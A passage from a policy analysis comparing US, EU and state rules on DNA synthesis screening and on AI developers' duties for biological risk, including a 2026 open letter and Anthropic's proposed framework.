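NTI wants the combined bill to cover companies whether their customers are American or foreign. S. 3741 defines a covered supplier by its sales to people in the United States, so it would not cover an American company that sold only abroad. NTI also wants NIST to test screening systems against sequences designed by AI.

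A narrower bill, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has gone further. It passed the House and reached the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50. It would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2027 to 2031. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes it as a bill to develop technical standards, whereas S. 3741 would require companies to screen. H.R. 3029 could still ease Endy's worry about money, although Congress would have to appropriate the funds separately.

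California has considered its own law, Assembly Bill 1864, which Gammack describes as seeking requirements similar to those in S. 3741. He gives California credit but wants a national law, because differing state rules would be hard to administer and buyers could easily avoid them by ordering elsewhere.

### Screening rules outside the United States

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for companies selling synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers in the European Union. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it before it becomes law. In Britain, a minister still described the government's screening guidance as voluntary in February 2026.

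Mehta and Hopkins also discuss a parallel effort in New Zealand. They think access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. They recommend aligning American standards with the international ones so that a company doesn't have to build a different system for each country.

This incentive is weaker for a company whose customers are mostly elsewhere. China has about a third of the world's providers but still has no national screening policy. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that the two governments should discuss screening in their AI talks, and that it is fairly easy to verify and harmless to either side's core interests. It adds that China's AI industry publishes more of its models openly, which makes safeguards harder to enforce there. On that view, an agreement about DNA suppliers would be more useful in China than one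 about AI models.

### What the law requires of AI developers

The EU AI Act imposes the strongest of the three main sets of duties on AI developers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and mitigate serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

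The Act therefore requires safeguards but does not specify them. The Commission's code of practice gives more detail and lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks that developers must always consider. A company that signs the code promises to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to release a model that exceeds that level. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

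California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. They must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

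SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for safeguards, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks the promises in its own plan. This makes the promises more reliable, since a company cannot publicly commit to a classifier on biology questions and then quietly drop it, although it can publish a new plan that promises less.

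New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

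| Law | Assessment and disclosure | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Required, but the developer chooses how to reduce the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Required | Only those in the developer's own plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required | Only those in the developer's own plan |

DNA suppliers have more specific duties than AI developers. Under the November policy, a certified supplier has to use a verified screening system, and NIST will test whether the system works. None of the three AI laws requires an outside body to confirm that a model refuses dangerous biology questions before the developer releases it. One reason is that experts can check a screening system by giving it a known sequence of concern and seeing whether it raises an alarm, but they agree less on which biology questions a chatbot should answer.

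The AI laws cover assistance with chemical weapons as well as biological ones. DNA screening cannot address chemical weapons, so on the supply side, much older treaty and licensing rules for precursors cover that risk.

### Biological tools and open models

All three AI laws target large general-purpose models, so most biological design tools fall outside them. Training the DNA model Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10^24 calculations, about a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the Californian one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, a 2023 US presidential order set a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 calculations, which Evo 2 would have exceeded. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

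The laws also allow developers to publish a model's weights. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they have systemic risk. Developers of those models have to mitigate the risk before release, so in principle the Act could lead them to filter their training data or keep the weights private. SB 53 would penalise a developer for publishing weights only if that breached its own plan.

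Federal research policy also leaves most computational work unrestricted. In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, this is work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, with significant consequences for society. The earlier policy relied mainly on a list of pathogens, but the new one can apply to any biological agent. Institutions must evaluate all their life-science research against it and can lose funding for up to five years.

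The policy's restrictions apply when a scientist plans to turn a computer design into a living agent that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern. A university team can therefore develop and publish a model that designs novel biological agents, provided nobody makes them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI.

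This follows Sandbrink's reasoning that a design harms nobody until someone makes it. It works well for the team that develops the model, whose laboratory work the policy covers, but less well for someone without federal funding who downloads the model, because neither the research policy nor the new screening policy applies directly to them.

### The open letter and Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, a large group of scientists, technology executives and national security experts published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The letter also asks for record-keeping, so that investigators can trace dangerous material to its source. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa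 Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the protein designer and Nobel laureate David Baker. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) adds that former White House officials signed it.

The letter's signatories say there is a real possibility that better AI models will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. They regard screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive responses. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by FAI, one of the letter's organisers. Their support is informative because their companies would have to do the screening, though a mandate would also bind their competitors.

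The letter asked Congress to act in its current session. Five months later, the White House adopted a policy that meets part of the request, including record-keeping, but applies only to suppliers that want federally funded customers.

Anthropic proposed a broader set of laws the same month. Its framework for governments covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and development. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first part would require developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The second part covers how society could withstand threats that AI may accelerate, particularly biological and cyber threats.

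The framework would require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks and answer to an agency for doing so, while SB 53 mainly holds a developer to its own plan. How much stricter this requirement would be in practice depends on whether the agency could reject a developer's judgement that its safeguards were adequate.

### Whether AI companies gain from rules on suppliers

AI companies have an interest in putting the duty on suppliers. Mandatory screening would place almost no burden on them, because DNA companies would run the checks and scientists would put up with the delays. ChinaTalk presents this as an advantage of screening, since governments could reduce the risk without slowing AI development. A critic could say that AI companies are creating a danger and asking a much smaller industry to contain it.

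AI developers could also benefit indirectly from screening. If lawmakers believed that screening had solved the problem, they might see less need to regulate models. A developer could also argue that good screening made it safe to relax its biology safeguards, which would please many of its customers. If an attack did happen, people might look first at the supplier that shipped the DNA.

The companies could reply, as Sandbrink argued, that checking orders works no matter where the attacker got the design. They can also point out that they maintain safeguards that no federal law requires, despite some burden on themselves and their users.

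This is a good argument for regulating suppliers, but it does not show that developers should have no legal duties. Competition can weaken developers' voluntary safeguards, just as it can weaken voluntary DNA screening, and several of the signatories lead companies that compete with one another. If voluntary compliance is not enough for companies that sell DNA, it seems unlikely to be enough for companies that sell expert advice on using it.

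Anthropic seems to accept this, since its framework would impose binding duties on developers, including Anthropic. The company also endorsed SB 53 before California adopted the bill. OpenAI was more cautious in 2025, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government. Signing the open letter doesn't commit a company to either position, because signatories ask Congress to regulate only the supply of DNA, RNA and the machines that make them.

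Duties on developers could also benefit the companies that propose them. Anthropic already tests its models for biological risks and has staff to run its safeguards, so a law requiring this would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. DNA screening raises the same concern about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, but Franz and colleagues argue that uniform screening standards make capture harder. Small AI developers have no equivalent of the free software for DNA screening, although the high thresholds in current laws exempt most of them.
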